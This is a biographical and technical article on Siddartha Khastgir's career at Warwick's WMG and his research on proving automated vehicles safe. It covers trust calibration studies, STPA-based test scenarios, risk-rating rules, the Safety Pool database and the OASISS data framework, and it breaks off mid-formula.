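# Siddartha Khastgir: career and work on proving automated vehicles safe

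## Education, posts and honours

Siddartha Khastgir is an engineer and professor who works on proving that self-driving vehicles are safe. As of late 2026 he is Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, the applied engineering department of the University of Warwick in England. According to the University of Warwick's *Safe Autonomy Research Group*, he leads research on AI safety and on autonomous systems for land, air and sea. He trained as a mechanical engineer in India, worked in the car industry there and in Germany, and came to Warwick in 2014 for a doctorate. He is a Chartered Engineer, a British professional title for engineers who have shown their competence to their peers, and a member of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE), the profession's main body in Britain.

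Kumar Bhattacharyya, an engineer who later sat in the House of Lords, founded WMG as Warwick Manufacturing Group in 1980 to improve British manufacturing through innovation and skills. By the end of 2025 it had around 800 staff and was Warwick's largest department, according to the University of Warwick's job advertisement *Lord Bhattacharyya Chair of Engineering Education* (2025). Much of its research involves companies, which helps explain how Khastgir, an engineer from the car industry, built an academic career there.

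### The basic terms

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for a sustained period, at least under some conditions. Cruise control and lane-keeping assistance are not ADSs because they leave part of the task to a driver. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself within set conditions, where it doesn't need a human to take over. A driverless taxi is a familiar example.

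Those set conditions make up the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which covers the road types, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. For example, a shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a business park may have been designed for one route, at under 20 miles an hour, in daylight and no more than light rain. Snow or a diversion onto a motorway would put the shuttle outside its ODD, though most human drivers would manage both.

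Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specified system does what is needed in real use. Suppose the shuttle's specification requires it to stop for people on marked crossings, and it always does, but workers at the business park cross wherever they like. The shuttle would pass verification but fail validation, because it is still dangerous to people who cross elsewhere.

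Safety assurance is the broader job of gathering evidence and arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of that evidence comes from testing an ADS in scenarios, which describe sequences of road events and conditions. For example, a cyclist might pull out around a parked van in low sun on a wet road. Engineers can run a scenario entirely in simulation, on public roads, or in a setting between the two.

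Before choosing scenarios, engineers need some idea of what can go wrong. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards by examining how a system's control actions can become unsafe. For example, a command to brake can come too late or when the road ahead is clear. The method can find dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed.

The person in the vehicle is also a source of risk. A driver who trusts an automated system too much may stop watching the road when the system still needs supervision, and one who trusts it too little may never switch it on. Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to what the system can do. One way to do this, which Khastgir and his colleagues call "informed safety", is to tell users the system's safety limits.

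### From Kharagpur to Warwick

Khastgir has a Bachelor of Technology in mechanical engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur, according to Everything Electric's *Siddartha Khastgir*, a speaker profile for a motor show. The profile does not date the degree. Bhattacharyya had studied at the same institute. Khastgir has said that before joining WMG he watched an interview in which Bhattacharyya recalled starting the department with a table, a chair and a secretary.

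Khastgir's link with Warwick began in 2009 with a two-month summer internship, according to his first-person profile in the university's *Humans of Warwick* series. Warwick offered him the chance to stay for a PhD, but he chose Germany. He says it was the dream destination for someone from India who wanted to work on cars, and that as a schoolboy he had not known Britain had a significant motor industry. He spent three years in Germany, so he must have arrived around 2011 if he went straight from there to the doctorate he began in 2014.

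In Germany, Khastgir worked for FEV, an engineering company that develops engines, software and other vehicle systems for carmakers. According to a biography published by FISITA, an international federation of automotive engineering societies, he led the development and testing of automotive software for series production, meaning cars built in volume for sale. He therefore had practical experience of testing vehicle software before he began researching it.

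The University of Warwick lists Tata Motors, the Indian carmaker, beside FEV as part of Khastgir's industry experience, but neither the university nor the biographies circulated by conference organisers give dates or a job title. Khastgir does not mention working there in his own account. He does say that he met Ratan Tata, the industrialist who led the company's parent group for many years, at about the time he left India. Tata advised him that "doing the right thing is always the right thing", and Khastgir says this made him more willing to oppose companies, establishments and governments over autonomous vehicles. He says people love and hate him for this in equal proportions.

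Paul Jennings, a professor at WMG who had brought Khastgir over for the internship, also brought him back from Germany. Khastgir had left the fast pace of the German car industry for the slow work of reading papers, which he calls "a shock I wasn't prepared for". Jennings told him that "the story of the journey is more powerful than the destination itself". Khastgir took this to mean that all doctoral students are heading for the same degree, and that what they learn and endure on the way sets them apart.

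Jennings also kept Khastgir at Warwick after his doctorate and let him set up and lead a research area on the safety of autonomous vehicles. This probably helped his later career more than the advice did, because many people with new doctorates spend years on other people's projects before they can direct their own. The account is a grateful recollection in a university publicity series, so it may be generous to Jennings, but evidence from the time also shows that he supported Khastgir. He nominated Khastgir for a national award while Khastgir was still a student, and praised both the research and his effect on "engineers at all levels", from schoolchildren to senior industrialists.

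### Posts since the doctorate

The dates are less certain from the end of his doctorate onwards. *Siddartha Khastgir*, an unofficial profile on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, dates his PhD to 2019 and describes a thesis on calibrating drivers' trust in automated driving systems. The year is plausible, since Muir (2020), in *Warwick academic sets safety standards*, a trade magazine report of 18 May 2020, called him "Dr" when describing the research fellowship he had won from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. The AcademicJobs profile also says that he was a Principal Engineer at Warwick between his student years and his professorship, but it gives no source, and WMG's short biography does not mention the post.

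He next appears as Head of Verification and Validation for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at WMG. His published biographies do not give the dates of this appointment or his professorship. He must have become a professor between Muir's report of May 2020 and 17 April 2024, when Terrapinn's conference page *Siddartha Khastgir* (2024) was last published. That page lists him as "Prof." and still gives the verification and validation title.

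By about 2025 he was Head of Safe Autonomy. The undated Humans of Warwick profile gives the new title, and in it Khastgir looks back over "the past 16 years" from an internship in 2009. The change therefore seems to have come between the spring of 2024 and some point in 2025. The date is hard to narrow further, partly because event organisers reuse old biographies. Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo's *Siddartha Khastgir*, a page for a show in Stuttgart in June 2026, has the new title in its heading and the old one in the first line of its text. The Terrapinn page draws on the same stock biography, so its job title could also have been out of date. But somebody had revised that page to add the professorship and a government advisory post, and would probably have corrected the job title too if it had changed.

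Later notices list him as Head of Safe Autonomy, including SCI's *Decoding Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the announcement of an online talk he was to give on 28 October 2026. The new title also fits his work better than the old one, which covered only the verification and validation of road vehicles. Verification and validation is one part of safety assurance, and the 2024 biography already listed work in aviation, shipping and healthcare.

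### Honours and professional service

Khastgir won his first well-documented national award as a doctoral student, when ITS (UK) named him Young Professional of the Year. ITS (UK) is an association of public bodies, companies and universities that promotes information technology in transport. IMechE's *International Young Members Chair wins prestigious award* reports that a panel of specialists from across the sector judged the nominations. ITS (UK) singled out his work on methods for testing autonomous vehicles, which it said would help make them dependable and commercially viable.

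According to the association's release, carried by the European transport network ERTICO, he shared the prize with Robert Burns, a consultant at Mouchel who had worked on the safe operation of a smart motorway scheme on the M1. IMechE's notice does not mention Burns. Neither announcement gives a year, but Highways Magazine reported that the same awards dinner took place alongside Traffex 2017, a trade show in Birmingham. The release also describes Khastgir, then 26, as one of the youngest chartered engineers in the country.

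By then he chaired IMechE's International Young Members Committee, which works with early-career engineers outside Britain, and sat on the institution's International Strategy Board. He was still chairman when IMechE interviewed him about his next honour in 2018, and he had helped to set up its first student chapter in India. He argued for this work on the grounds that some organisations abroad had never heard of IMechE and that engineers there were missing the benefits of professional registration. He also said that sitting on IMechE's committees had taught him to understand different opinions and reach a consensus, which universities do not teach. This skill was useful because he was already representing Britain on an international committee for driverless cars, and such committees work largely by consensus.

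In 2018 the business magazine Forbes named Khastgir on the Industry list of its *30 Under 30 Europe*, which picks out innovators and "disruptors" under thirty. IMechE said he was selected for his research on autonomous vehicle safety and his work on international standards. Khastgir thought that applying the research outside the university was one of the reasons, and that his work with young engineers had also helped. The listing is a sign of promise and visibility, but Forbes does not examine research as journal reviewers or doctoral examiners do.

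AcademicJobs credits him with several smaller awards: Young Engineer of the Year from the technology industry body TechWorks in 2017, a top-thirty place that year in STEM for Britain (a competition in which young researchers present their work to members of Parliament), and a Young Alumni Achiever Award from IIT Kharagpur in 2018. The site gives no evidence for these, so they deserve less weight than awards announced by the awarding bodies or his employer.

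Two larger honours followed in 2026, both recognising his influence on how the industry and its regulators work. In July the British Standards Institution (BSI), which represents Britain in writing international standards, gave him the Leadership Award in the Standards Makers category of its annual Impact Awards. The awards go to people and organisations that write standards, many of them volunteers, and to those that put standards to use. Rosie Harper, who manages transport standards at BSI, said Khastgir had won for leading the development of international standards for autonomous driving and for active safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. In the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor wins prestigious BSI Impact Award* (2026), Khastgir said he had spent more than a decade in international standardisation, so he started while still a doctoral student. He also said that in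 governing AI and autonomy "global cooperation is not a choice but a necessity".

IMechE presented Khastgir with the James Clayton Prize at its annual dinner in Glasgow on 5 November 2026, for "outstanding leadership in making autonomous and AI-enabled transport safer" and for helping to shape standards, regulations and public understanding around the world. The institution regards it as its most prestigious annual award. According to IMechE's *James Clayton Prize*, the award dates from the 1940s and is worth up to £10,000, which may be divided among as many as four winners. Members of any grade, in any country, can enter and may nominate themselves, but a proposer and a seconder must each supply an independent citation. An awards committee then makes a recommendation to the trustees, who decide.

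Only members can win the prize, so it does not rank Khastgir against his whole field, and the institution was honouring someone who had served on its committees for years. The reasons for the award are a little unusual for this prize. Under its terms, candidates will best show their achievement through a recent product, research project or piece of experimental work, typically from the previous five years or so. The 2025 winner fits that description closely. Brunel University of London's *Professor Hussam Jouhara Receives 2025 James Clayton Prize* describes a thermal engineer who holds several patents and works on heat exchangers. Khastgir's citation praises his leadership and his effect on rules and public understanding, and names no device, method or experiment.

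## Doctoral research on drivers' trust and on finding failures

Khastgir's thesis, *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers' trust*, deals with how to bring drivers' trust in an automated driving system to the right level and how to find test scenarios that show what the system can't do. The two problems are connected because Khastgir proposed to adjust trust by telling drivers about a system's capabilities and limits, and testing has to identify those limits first.

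He did much of this work with his WMG colleagues Stewart Birrell, Gunwant Dhadyalla and Paul Jennings, who co-wrote his papers on trust, testing and risk ratings. Birrell, who was interested in how people deal with automated vehicles, also supervised Ulahannan's *Information Requirements for Future HMI in Partially Automated Vehicles* (2019), another Warwick doctoral thesis, on what drivers of partly automated cars need to know.

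### Misuse, disuse and two kinds of trust

Too much trust can lead people to misuse a system by relying on it for tasks it wasn't designed to perform, while too little can lead to disuse, where they leave it off even though it would work well. In *Calibrating trust to increase the use of automated systems in a vehicle*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2016) stressed that trust also changes with experience. A driver who trusts a new car to the right degree may trust it too much after a year without incident.

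Khastgir and his co-authors also distinguished trust "in" a system, which is confidence that it will do what it is supposed to, from trust "with" it, which means knowing its limits and being able to work around them. They explained the difference to participants in their main experiment with the example of a mobile phone. Someone who believes the phone will make calls as advertised has trust in it, while someone who knows that calls drop out in the kitchen, and so makes them from the living room, has trust with it.

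Drivers can learn about a system before they set off, for example from an owner's manual, or during the journey, from displays that show its condition and what it will do next. The researchers called the first kind static knowledge and the second real-time knowledge, and the experiment tested only static knowledge.

### The 2018 simulator study

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, recruited 56 licensed drivers, of whom 48 finished. Simulator sickness and technical problems stopped the other eight. Each participant sat in the front passenger seat of a Land Rover Evoque body surrounded by a screen, and took two automated trips through a digital copy of the Warwick campus. A complete trip lasted about ten minutes. The simulated vehicle was at Level 4, so participants had no driving to do. They could press a handheld emergency stop button whenever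 they thought the vehicle wouldn't cope.

Each complete trip contained five hazards. A pedestrian suddenly turned into the vehicle's path, and another car came out from the side. The vehicle sped up as it approached a roundabout when it should have braked, and joined a roundabout when another car had right of way. In fog or rain, it failed to detect traffic lights in time. The low-capability system could handle one of these hazards without help, and the high-capability system could handle four.

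Twenty-one people rode twice with the low-capability system and 12 rode twice with the high-capability one. The other 15 formed a control group and rode once with each system, eight of them starting with the low-capability one. They were told only that the systems came from different suppliers.

Because participants could not be hurt in the simulator, the researchers used a points game to give them something to lose. Participants earned one point for every second in automated mode and 200 points for a necessary stop. They lost 200 points for an unnecessary stop and 10,000 for a crash, which also ended the trip.

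Before the second trip, the researchers read everyone outside the control group a script about the system's limits and the reasons for them. For example, participants heard that the supplier had saved money on the camera, and that cheap cameras struggle to detect objects in rain, snow or fog. The researchers hoped that people who understood the cause would recognise other situations in which the camera might fail. After each trip, participants marked their trust on a 100-millimetre scale, which the researchers converted to percentages.

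| Average per person | Low capability: before and after briefing | High capability: before and after briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 32.4% → 65.4% | 54.2% → 70.5% |
| Trust with the system | 49.2% → 64.9% | 53.7% → 59.7% |
| Unneeded stops | 0.47 → 2.67 | 1.73 → 1.36 |
| Crashes | 1.00 → 0.38 | 0.58 → 0.42 |

The rise in trust in the system was statistically significant (p = 0.000002). Trust with the system also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.065). In the control group, trust in the system did not change significantly between trips (p = 0.75).

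In the low-capability group, the increase in unneeded stops and the fall in crashes were both significant. In the high-capability group, neither measure changed significantly. That group's average number of unneeded stops fell from 1.73 to 1.36 with one outlier excluded from each trip, and from 2.41 to 1.67 with everyone included (p = 0.45). The paper gives two different figures for the group's crashes before the briefing, 0.58 and 0.50.

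### Whether trust became better calibrated

After the briefing, people trusted two very unequal systems almost equally. The gap between the two groups' trust ratings shrank from about 22 percentage points to 5, although one system still needed help with four out of five hazards and the other with only one. Khastgir and colleagues wanted trust to match an objective measure of trustworthiness, and by that standard the ratings moved the wrong way.

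The ratings make more sense given how the researchers explained trust to participants, which included the phrase "it does what it says on the box". Someone who has been told that a camera fails in fog, and then sees it fail in fog, could reasonably give a high score. In that case, the score measures how well the vehicle matches its description, and an unsafe vehicle that was accurately described could score as high as a safe one.

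The researchers concluded that systems of different capability could earn similar trust if drivers knew their true limits. They recognised that a manufacturer might take this as a reason to sell a poor system with a good briefing. They replied that the briefing had also led to many more unnecessary stops in the low-capability group, so "very low capability and too much knowledge" was not a good solution. They expected some combination of capability and information to work best, and advised manufacturers to build highly capable systems and use information to cover the remaining gaps. This answers the concern about manufacturers selling poor systems, but it doesn't explain why 65% was the right level of trust in a system that could handle only one hazard in five.

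Their conclusion that capability had no effect on trust once people had the information also relies on a statistical test that doesn't quite support it. The test compared how much the briefing raised trust in each group, not the final levels of trust. The result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and with only 33 people, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

A bigger problem is that all 21 people in the low-capability group crashed on their first trip, so their average trust rating of 32.4% came after a crash. Only eight of them crashed on the second trip, so some of the rise in trust may have come from having a better ride. In another simulator study, Mishler (2019) found that trust fell after an automation failure and then partly recovered without any special effort to repair it. The crashes also complicate the count of unneeded stops, because they cut the first trip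 short and left people less time to press the button.

The control group can't settle the matter because its members changed systems between trips, so nobody rode twice with the same system without a briefing. Their ratings also showed no detectable difference between the two systems. The group was small, but the trust scale may not have been very sensitive to capability. The script's wording may also have affected the ratings, since it told listeners that earlier test results had been "extremely positive".

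The fall in crashes is better evidence for the briefing than the trust ratings are, and it matters most for safety. Crashes among the same 21 people fell from 21 to eight. Practice could account for some of this, because participants met the same kinds of hazard on both trips. Most of the crashes happened because people intervened too late, which suggests that many saw the danger but misjudged when the vehicle would fail to deal with it.

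The researchers built the idea of informed safety on these results. They wanted drivers to know a system's intentions as well as its limits, and to understand enough about how it works to deal with unexpected situations. They intended this knowledge to lower trust that was too high and raise trust that was too low. In practice, the experiment tested only raising trust, since average trust began low or moderate and rose in both groups. The researchers also suggested replacing manuals, which few people read, with short videos or virtual tours at the dealership, but had not yet tested these.

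They thought real-time information would reduce the unneeded stops. In an earlier thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen had found that showing drivers what the car was sensing helped them adjust their trust but brought no major safety benefit. Later work has given more support to explaining a system's limits in advance. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites Khastgir's studies among the evidence that this reduces the effect of errors on trust. It also suggests that people calibrate their trust to what they think a system can do, which may differ from what it can do. An accurate briefing is therefore crucial.

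In its entry to the 2021 national assessment of university research, Warwick credited *Calibrating trust through knowledge* with helping it to lead the work on users at Midlands Future Mobility, a £25 million vehicle testbed, and to win £518,000 of user trials funded by Jaguar Land Rover. Universities write these entries to show their research at its best, but industry funding on this scale suggests that Jaguar Land Rover found the approach useful.

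### Hazard-based testing

Engineers must find out where a system fails before they can brief drivers on it accurately. Driving the system around until something goes wrong is slow. In a talk at WMG's *European STAMP Workshop and Conference (ESWC) 2020*, Khastgir cited an estimate that automated vehicles would need to drive 11 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they were 20% better than human drivers. Even that distance would prove little if the vehicles covered it on straight roads in sunshine. He argued for "smart" miles, tests that concentrate on situations likely to expose a failure.

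The approach grew out of interviews with eighteen industry experts about what makes a good test, reported in *The Science of Testing* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018). The experts said a good scenario tests a safety goal and the ways a system may fail. They also had trouble deciding what should count as a pass. Khastgir and colleagues proposed adding "hazard-based testing" to the traditional practice of testing a system against its requirements. Engineers would identify hazards, create a test scenario for each one, and set the criteria for passing.

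Khastgir chose STPA for finding the hazards. Leveson's *STPA Primer* (2013) contrasts it with older methods, which concentrate on components that break. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For each control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous to leave it out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

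Khastgir added a step that turns the results into tests. His example in *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System* (Khastgir, 2021) is a low-speed Level 4 shuttle. One unsafe control action is that the path-planning software doesn't command the brakes when the shuttle is moving and an obstacle is in front of it. This could happen if the software's internal picture of the road showed a clear path because the component that detects obstacles hadn't reported the obstacle.

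The analyst then asks why the detector might miss the obstacle. One possible cause is that the data from all the sensors arrives late. The system could detect a delay in a single sensor because its data would not match the rest, but when all the sensors are late by the same amount, their data matches and looks normal.

This gives the engineer the quantities to vary in the test: the shuttle's speed, the obstacle's position, the length of the delay, and which sensor data it affects. For instance, a pedestrian might step in front of the shuttle at 15 km/h while all the sensor data is half a second late. In that half second, the shuttle would travel about two metres while its software still placed the pedestrian on the pavement. To pass, the detector must report the pedestrian and the path planner must register that the path is blocked. Khastgir gets these criteria by reversing the faults that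 led to the unsafe action, which addresses the experts' difficulty in defining a pass.

For the whole shuttle, 12 control actions led to 70 unsafe control actions, 250 quantities to vary and more than 3,000 scenarios. The method is clearly productive, but these figures don't measure how many of the scenarios would expose a real fault or how many important ones are missing. John Thomas, an STPA specialist who wrote the 2021 journal paper on the method with Khastgir, Simon Brewerton and Jennings, has since worked on missing scenarios. His *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) proposes a more formal procedure to help new analysts who get stuck and to let reviewers find gaps. This suggests that the quality of the results had depended a good deal on the analyst.

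Others besides Khastgir have derived tests from STPA. *An automatic safety-based test case generation approach based on systems-theoretic process analysis*, from the University of Stuttgart, describes a way to generate software tests automatically from the results of a safety analysis. Khastgir's method is for whole vehicles on the road, and includes the scenery, traffic and weather.

*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, a 2023 Warwick paper, extended the method to mistakes by people. In its example, a safety driver brakes too late for a roundabout because the dashboard still shows the ADS as active after the system has switched off. Testers can recreate this by delaying the dashboard update. This connects the two halves of the thesis, because the test is used to find conditions in which a driver would wrongly trust the vehicle.

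### Making risk ratings consistent

Engineers must also decide which hazards need the most attention. The car industry does this under ISO 26262, an international standard on dangers from faulty vehicle electronics. Experts rate each dangerous event for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). A table in the standard combines the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The levels run from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Events below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

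Different experts often give the same event different ratings. Companies also have a reason to prefer low ratings, since higher ones require more rigorous development, which is expensive. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce the disagreement by writing rules that turn measurable facts into ratings for severity and controllability.

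Suppose a driverless pod with fairly strong brakes is travelling at 15 km/h, and a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h crosses five metres ahead. The rules give a severity of S2 on a scale from S0 to S3. The pod would reach the pedestrian in 1.2 seconds, so the controllability is C1 on a scale from C0 to C3, the hardest to control. If the situation arises on almost every journey, the result is ASIL A. At 20 km/h, with everything else the same, the severity becomes S3, the controllability C3 and the result ASIL D. Two teams could therefore follow the rules correctly and reach opposite ends of the ASIL scale because they assumed slightly different speeds.

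Khastgir and colleagues tested the rules with twelve safety experts and engineers from North America and Europe. Working in three groups of four, the participants rated two events, a pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist and a pod braking when it shouldn't. There were four 25-minute rounds, and the participants received the rules before the third. The organisers reshuffled the groups after the first and third rounds.

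| Round | Rules | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Three different ratings, from A to C | Three different ratings, from QM to B |
| 2 | No | Two groups at C, one at QM | Two groups at A, one at QM |
| 3 | Yes | Three different ratings | Three different ratings |
| 4 | Yes | Ratings up to two levels apart | All three groups at A |

The trial gave clear evidence that experienced people disagree, but much weaker evidence that the rules help. Agreement fell when the rules were introduced, and the groups agreed fully on only one event in the last round. One group rated that event's severity higher than the others did, so the groups reached the same ASIL from different ratings. Two groups had already agreed on A for that event before they saw the rules, and more discussion might have persuaded the third. Disagreement over controllability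 increased with the rules.

The researchers attributed much of this to the shortened rules used in the workshop. These left out details such as the type of collision, so the experts made their own assumptions. The researchers had also provided no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to give it the highest rating, but the groups disagreed about that too. Two of the three groups still said the rules made the process more objective.

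Consistency alone would not be enough, because a bad rule can lead everyone to the same wrong answer. The organisers told participants not to question whether the rules were valid, but some entries look doubtful. For example, with strong brakes and less than a second to a collision, the rules rate a pod below 11 km/h as harder to control than one at 11 to 16 km/h, although the slower pod needs less time to stop. Controllability is also hard to apply to a vehicle with no driver. Monkhouse (2022) found in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* that engineers need to rethink it even for vehicles where a person and a machine share control.

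Khastgir and his colleagues revised the rules after the trial and planned to keep testing them until different groups agreed. In Automotive IQ's *Objective Approach to Hazard Analysis of Automated Systems in Vehicles*, the organisers invited safety experts to try the new version at the fourth workshop in the series, in Frankfurt. This time they also wanted to find out whether the approach was valid.

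## The fellowship and the research group

Khastgir used a Future Leaders Fellowship from UKRI to turn the testing ideas from his doctorate into a long research programme. The UK government named him in the second wave of fellows, probably in 2019, and the University of Warwick still called him "Mr" in its list of seven new fellows. WMG publicised the award in May 2020. In October 2020 the scheme offered researchers up to £1.5 million over four to seven years (MediWales, 2020), and Khastgir's fellowship was for seven.

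The fellowship grant was £1,110,158, according to *Accelerating the deployment of automated driving technologies through advanced testing*, part of the University of Warwick's entry to the 2021 national research assessment. Press reports put it at £1.2 million.

Electronic Specifier's *Autonomous vehicle safety standards to be set by WMG* describes three strands of work, each a different way to find situations in which automated vehicles fail. One uses machine learning to create test cases. When a cyclist pulls out, the speeds of the vehicle and the cyclist, the gap between them and the lighting can all vary, and engineers can't test every combination. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model from the tests run so far and uses it to choose the next one, such as a test close to conditions where the vehicle nearly failed or one where the model's predictions are least certain.

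Another strand deals with the "safety of the intended function", which covers dangers that arise when nothing in a system is broken but it can't handle the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. For this strand, Khastgir planned to build on the STPA method from his doctorate. The remaining strand turns real-world data into scenarios that a simulator can run. Some details have to be reconstructed, because a crash report may record only that a car turned across a motorcycle, while a simulator needs the road layout and every vehicle's position and speed.

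### Why miles are a poor measure

The estimate of 11 billion miles that Khastgir often cites comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It is the distance that an automated fleet that really was 20% safer than human drivers would have to travel to have an 80% chance of being shown to be safer, with 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumed that the fleet's fatal failures would occur independently and at a constant rate. News reports tend to leave out these conditions.

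A simpler calculation shows why testing for rare crashes takes so many miles. Suppose a fleet drives *d* miles without a death. If its true death rate were *r* per mile, the chance of such a record would be e^(−*rd*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, engineers need that chance to fall to 5%, which happens when *rd* is about 3. At the American death rate, *d* is about 275 million miles.

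Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet was no worse than human drivers, and many good fleets would fail the test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of doing so.

Proving a 20% improvement takes far longer because chance can hide a difference of that size. Over a billion miles, human drivers would have about 11 deaths and the safer fleet about nine, which are too close to tell apart with confidence. Over 11 billion miles, the figures would be about 120 and 96, and chance would typically change each by only about ten.

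The argument is much weaker for less serious crashes, which happen more often. Kalra and Paddock's figure for the same comparison using injuries was 161 million miles, which a large robotaxi fleet could drive. Their assumption of a constant rate also favors road testing, because each software update may change how a vehicle drives, making the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current version.

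Khastgir's objection that miles on easy roads prove little is separate from the statistical problem. A company that wants to operate in central London could answer his objection by testing there, but it would still need an enormous number of miles to learn much about the rate of deaths.

### What smart miles can show

Khastgir's alternative, smart miles, takes far less driving. Suppose a car has trouble only when a cyclist pulls out on a wet road in low sun, which happens once in ten million miles. A simulator can quickly produce a thousand versions of that situation.

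However, smart miles are much better at finding faults than at proving that few remain, because tests of chosen situations don't show how often those situations occur. Three crashes in the thousand tests would mean one crash in about 3.3 billion miles, but only if the estimate of one encounter in ten million miles is right and the simulated tests match the real encounters. To work out the total risk, engineers would need the same information for every other dangerous situation, including those nobody has thought of.

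Other researchers have run into the same problem. Schäfer and Cichon wrote in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) that the step from a list of operating conditions to test cases remains unstructured and that "completeness is theoretical". *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes coverage as an open challenge because common ways of choosing test values don't measure it. A Chinese delegate from Tsinghua University told a UN meeting that unknown scenarios persist even after extensive testing, according to UNECE's *SOTIF and ADS Driving Safety Evaluations* (2025).

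Simulation adds its own uncertainty, because a car that handles simulated rain well may handle real rain badly if its software responds to the two differently. Khastgir's group has a £500,000 project on this problem. According to the University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives*, there is no standard way to measure how faithful synthetic data is. The project aims to judge fidelity by how the driving software responds to an image, since an image that looks realistic to people can still mislead the software.

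### The Safety Pool database

The fellowship was also meant to contribute to a national database of test scenarios. WMG founded the Safety Pool Scenario Database with Deepen AI, a company that makes tools for labelling sensor data. On 29 April 2021, the University of Warwick's *Autonomous cars expert* (2021) called the database the world's largest public one for testing driverless cars. The university's projects page, which mentions a standard from 2025, says it holds more than 250,000 scenarios.

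Each scenario is labelled with features of the ODD, such as a roundabout, heavy rain or darkness. The labels use vocabulary from standards that Khastgir helped to write. A tester can describe a vehicle's ODD in the same terms and search for matching scenarios. For a shuttle designed for low speeds, daylight and light rain, the search would leave out motorways and snow. This saves a lot of work, since a vehicle that can't exceed 50 km/h doesn't need motorway tests, as the University of Warwick pointed out when it announced a related standard.

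Matching labels can be too crude, though. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), written for a separate British scenario catalogue called MUSICC, concluded that writing an ODD as a simple search query would not support all its likely uses. For example, a car's makers may allow 60 mph on dry roads but only 40 mph in rain. A search that checked speed and weather separately would return scenarios at 60 mph in the rain. Testers also need some scenarios just outside the ODD, to check whether the vehicle recognises that it has reached its limits. The Safety Pool team has been developing better tools for checking and searching ODDs.

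The Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles for sale in Britain, has funded WMG to develop methods and training for its engineers, using scenarios stored in Safety Pool. For Transport Canada, the group built a library from the national collision database, consumer safety tests, technical regulations and Canadian traffic rules. The Japanese parts maker DENSO commissioned scenarios derived from both STPA and ODDs, and a way to analyse coverage. Two large European projects, SUNRISE and SYNERGIES, also draw on Safety Pool.

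These users show that regulators and industry take Safety Pool seriously, although most of them are WMG's clients or research partners. The number of scenarios is harder to interpret, because a quarter of a million could include many that differ only slightly. Khastgir's analysis of one low-speed shuttle alone produced more than 3,000.

### OASISS and the data behind driving AI

In September 2023 WMG began the DriveSafeAI project with Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software. Wayve uses "end-to-end" machine learning, in which a model learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Such a system may not have a separate obstacle detector for engineers to examine, so it makes sense to look closely at the data used to train and test it.

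The University of Warwick put the project's value at £1.9 million in 2024 and 2025, but its undated *Test Scenario* gives £1.8 million. The money came through an £18.5 million government competition, which Automotive Testing Technology International dates to October 2022.

The project's main published result is OASISS ("ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems"), a framework for judging whether a dataset suits the place where a vehicle will operate. Khastgir introduced it in a 2025 conference paper with Jerein Jeyachandran, Xingyu Zhao and Paul Jennings of WMG and Eric Barbier of Wayve. The framework separates the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions the vehicle will meet in use.

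The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) uses snow in London to explain the difference. Suppose a company hasn't designed its car to drive in snow but wants to operate in London, where it occasionally snows. Snow is outside the ODD but inside the target operational domain.

**Completeness.** The assessor checks that the training and test data contain all the relevant conditions. In this case the data must include snow, because the car needs to respond to it safely, even if that means pulling over or not setting off. According to MATT3R, a company that sells driving data, OASISS scores each element as present or absent. The scores also cover "micro-parameters", small details such as worn lane markings or the reflectivity of a pedestrian's clothes, which an ODD usually leaves out but which can affect what the software detects.

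To check representativeness, the assessor compares how often conditions appear in the data with how often they occur where the car will operate. A dataset for a rainy city, for example, should reflect how often it rains there.

The developer can then make an acceptability argument, giving evidence that the system is safe despite any remaining gaps. A company with no snow data might argue that it takes its cars off the road whenever snow is forecast. It would have to show that the forecasts are reliable enough and that it can recall every car in time.

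Khastgir and his colleagues developed the second step in a follow-up paper. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divided driving conditions into categories and measured the total variation distance between the dataset and the real world:

*D* = ½ Σ |*s* − *t*|

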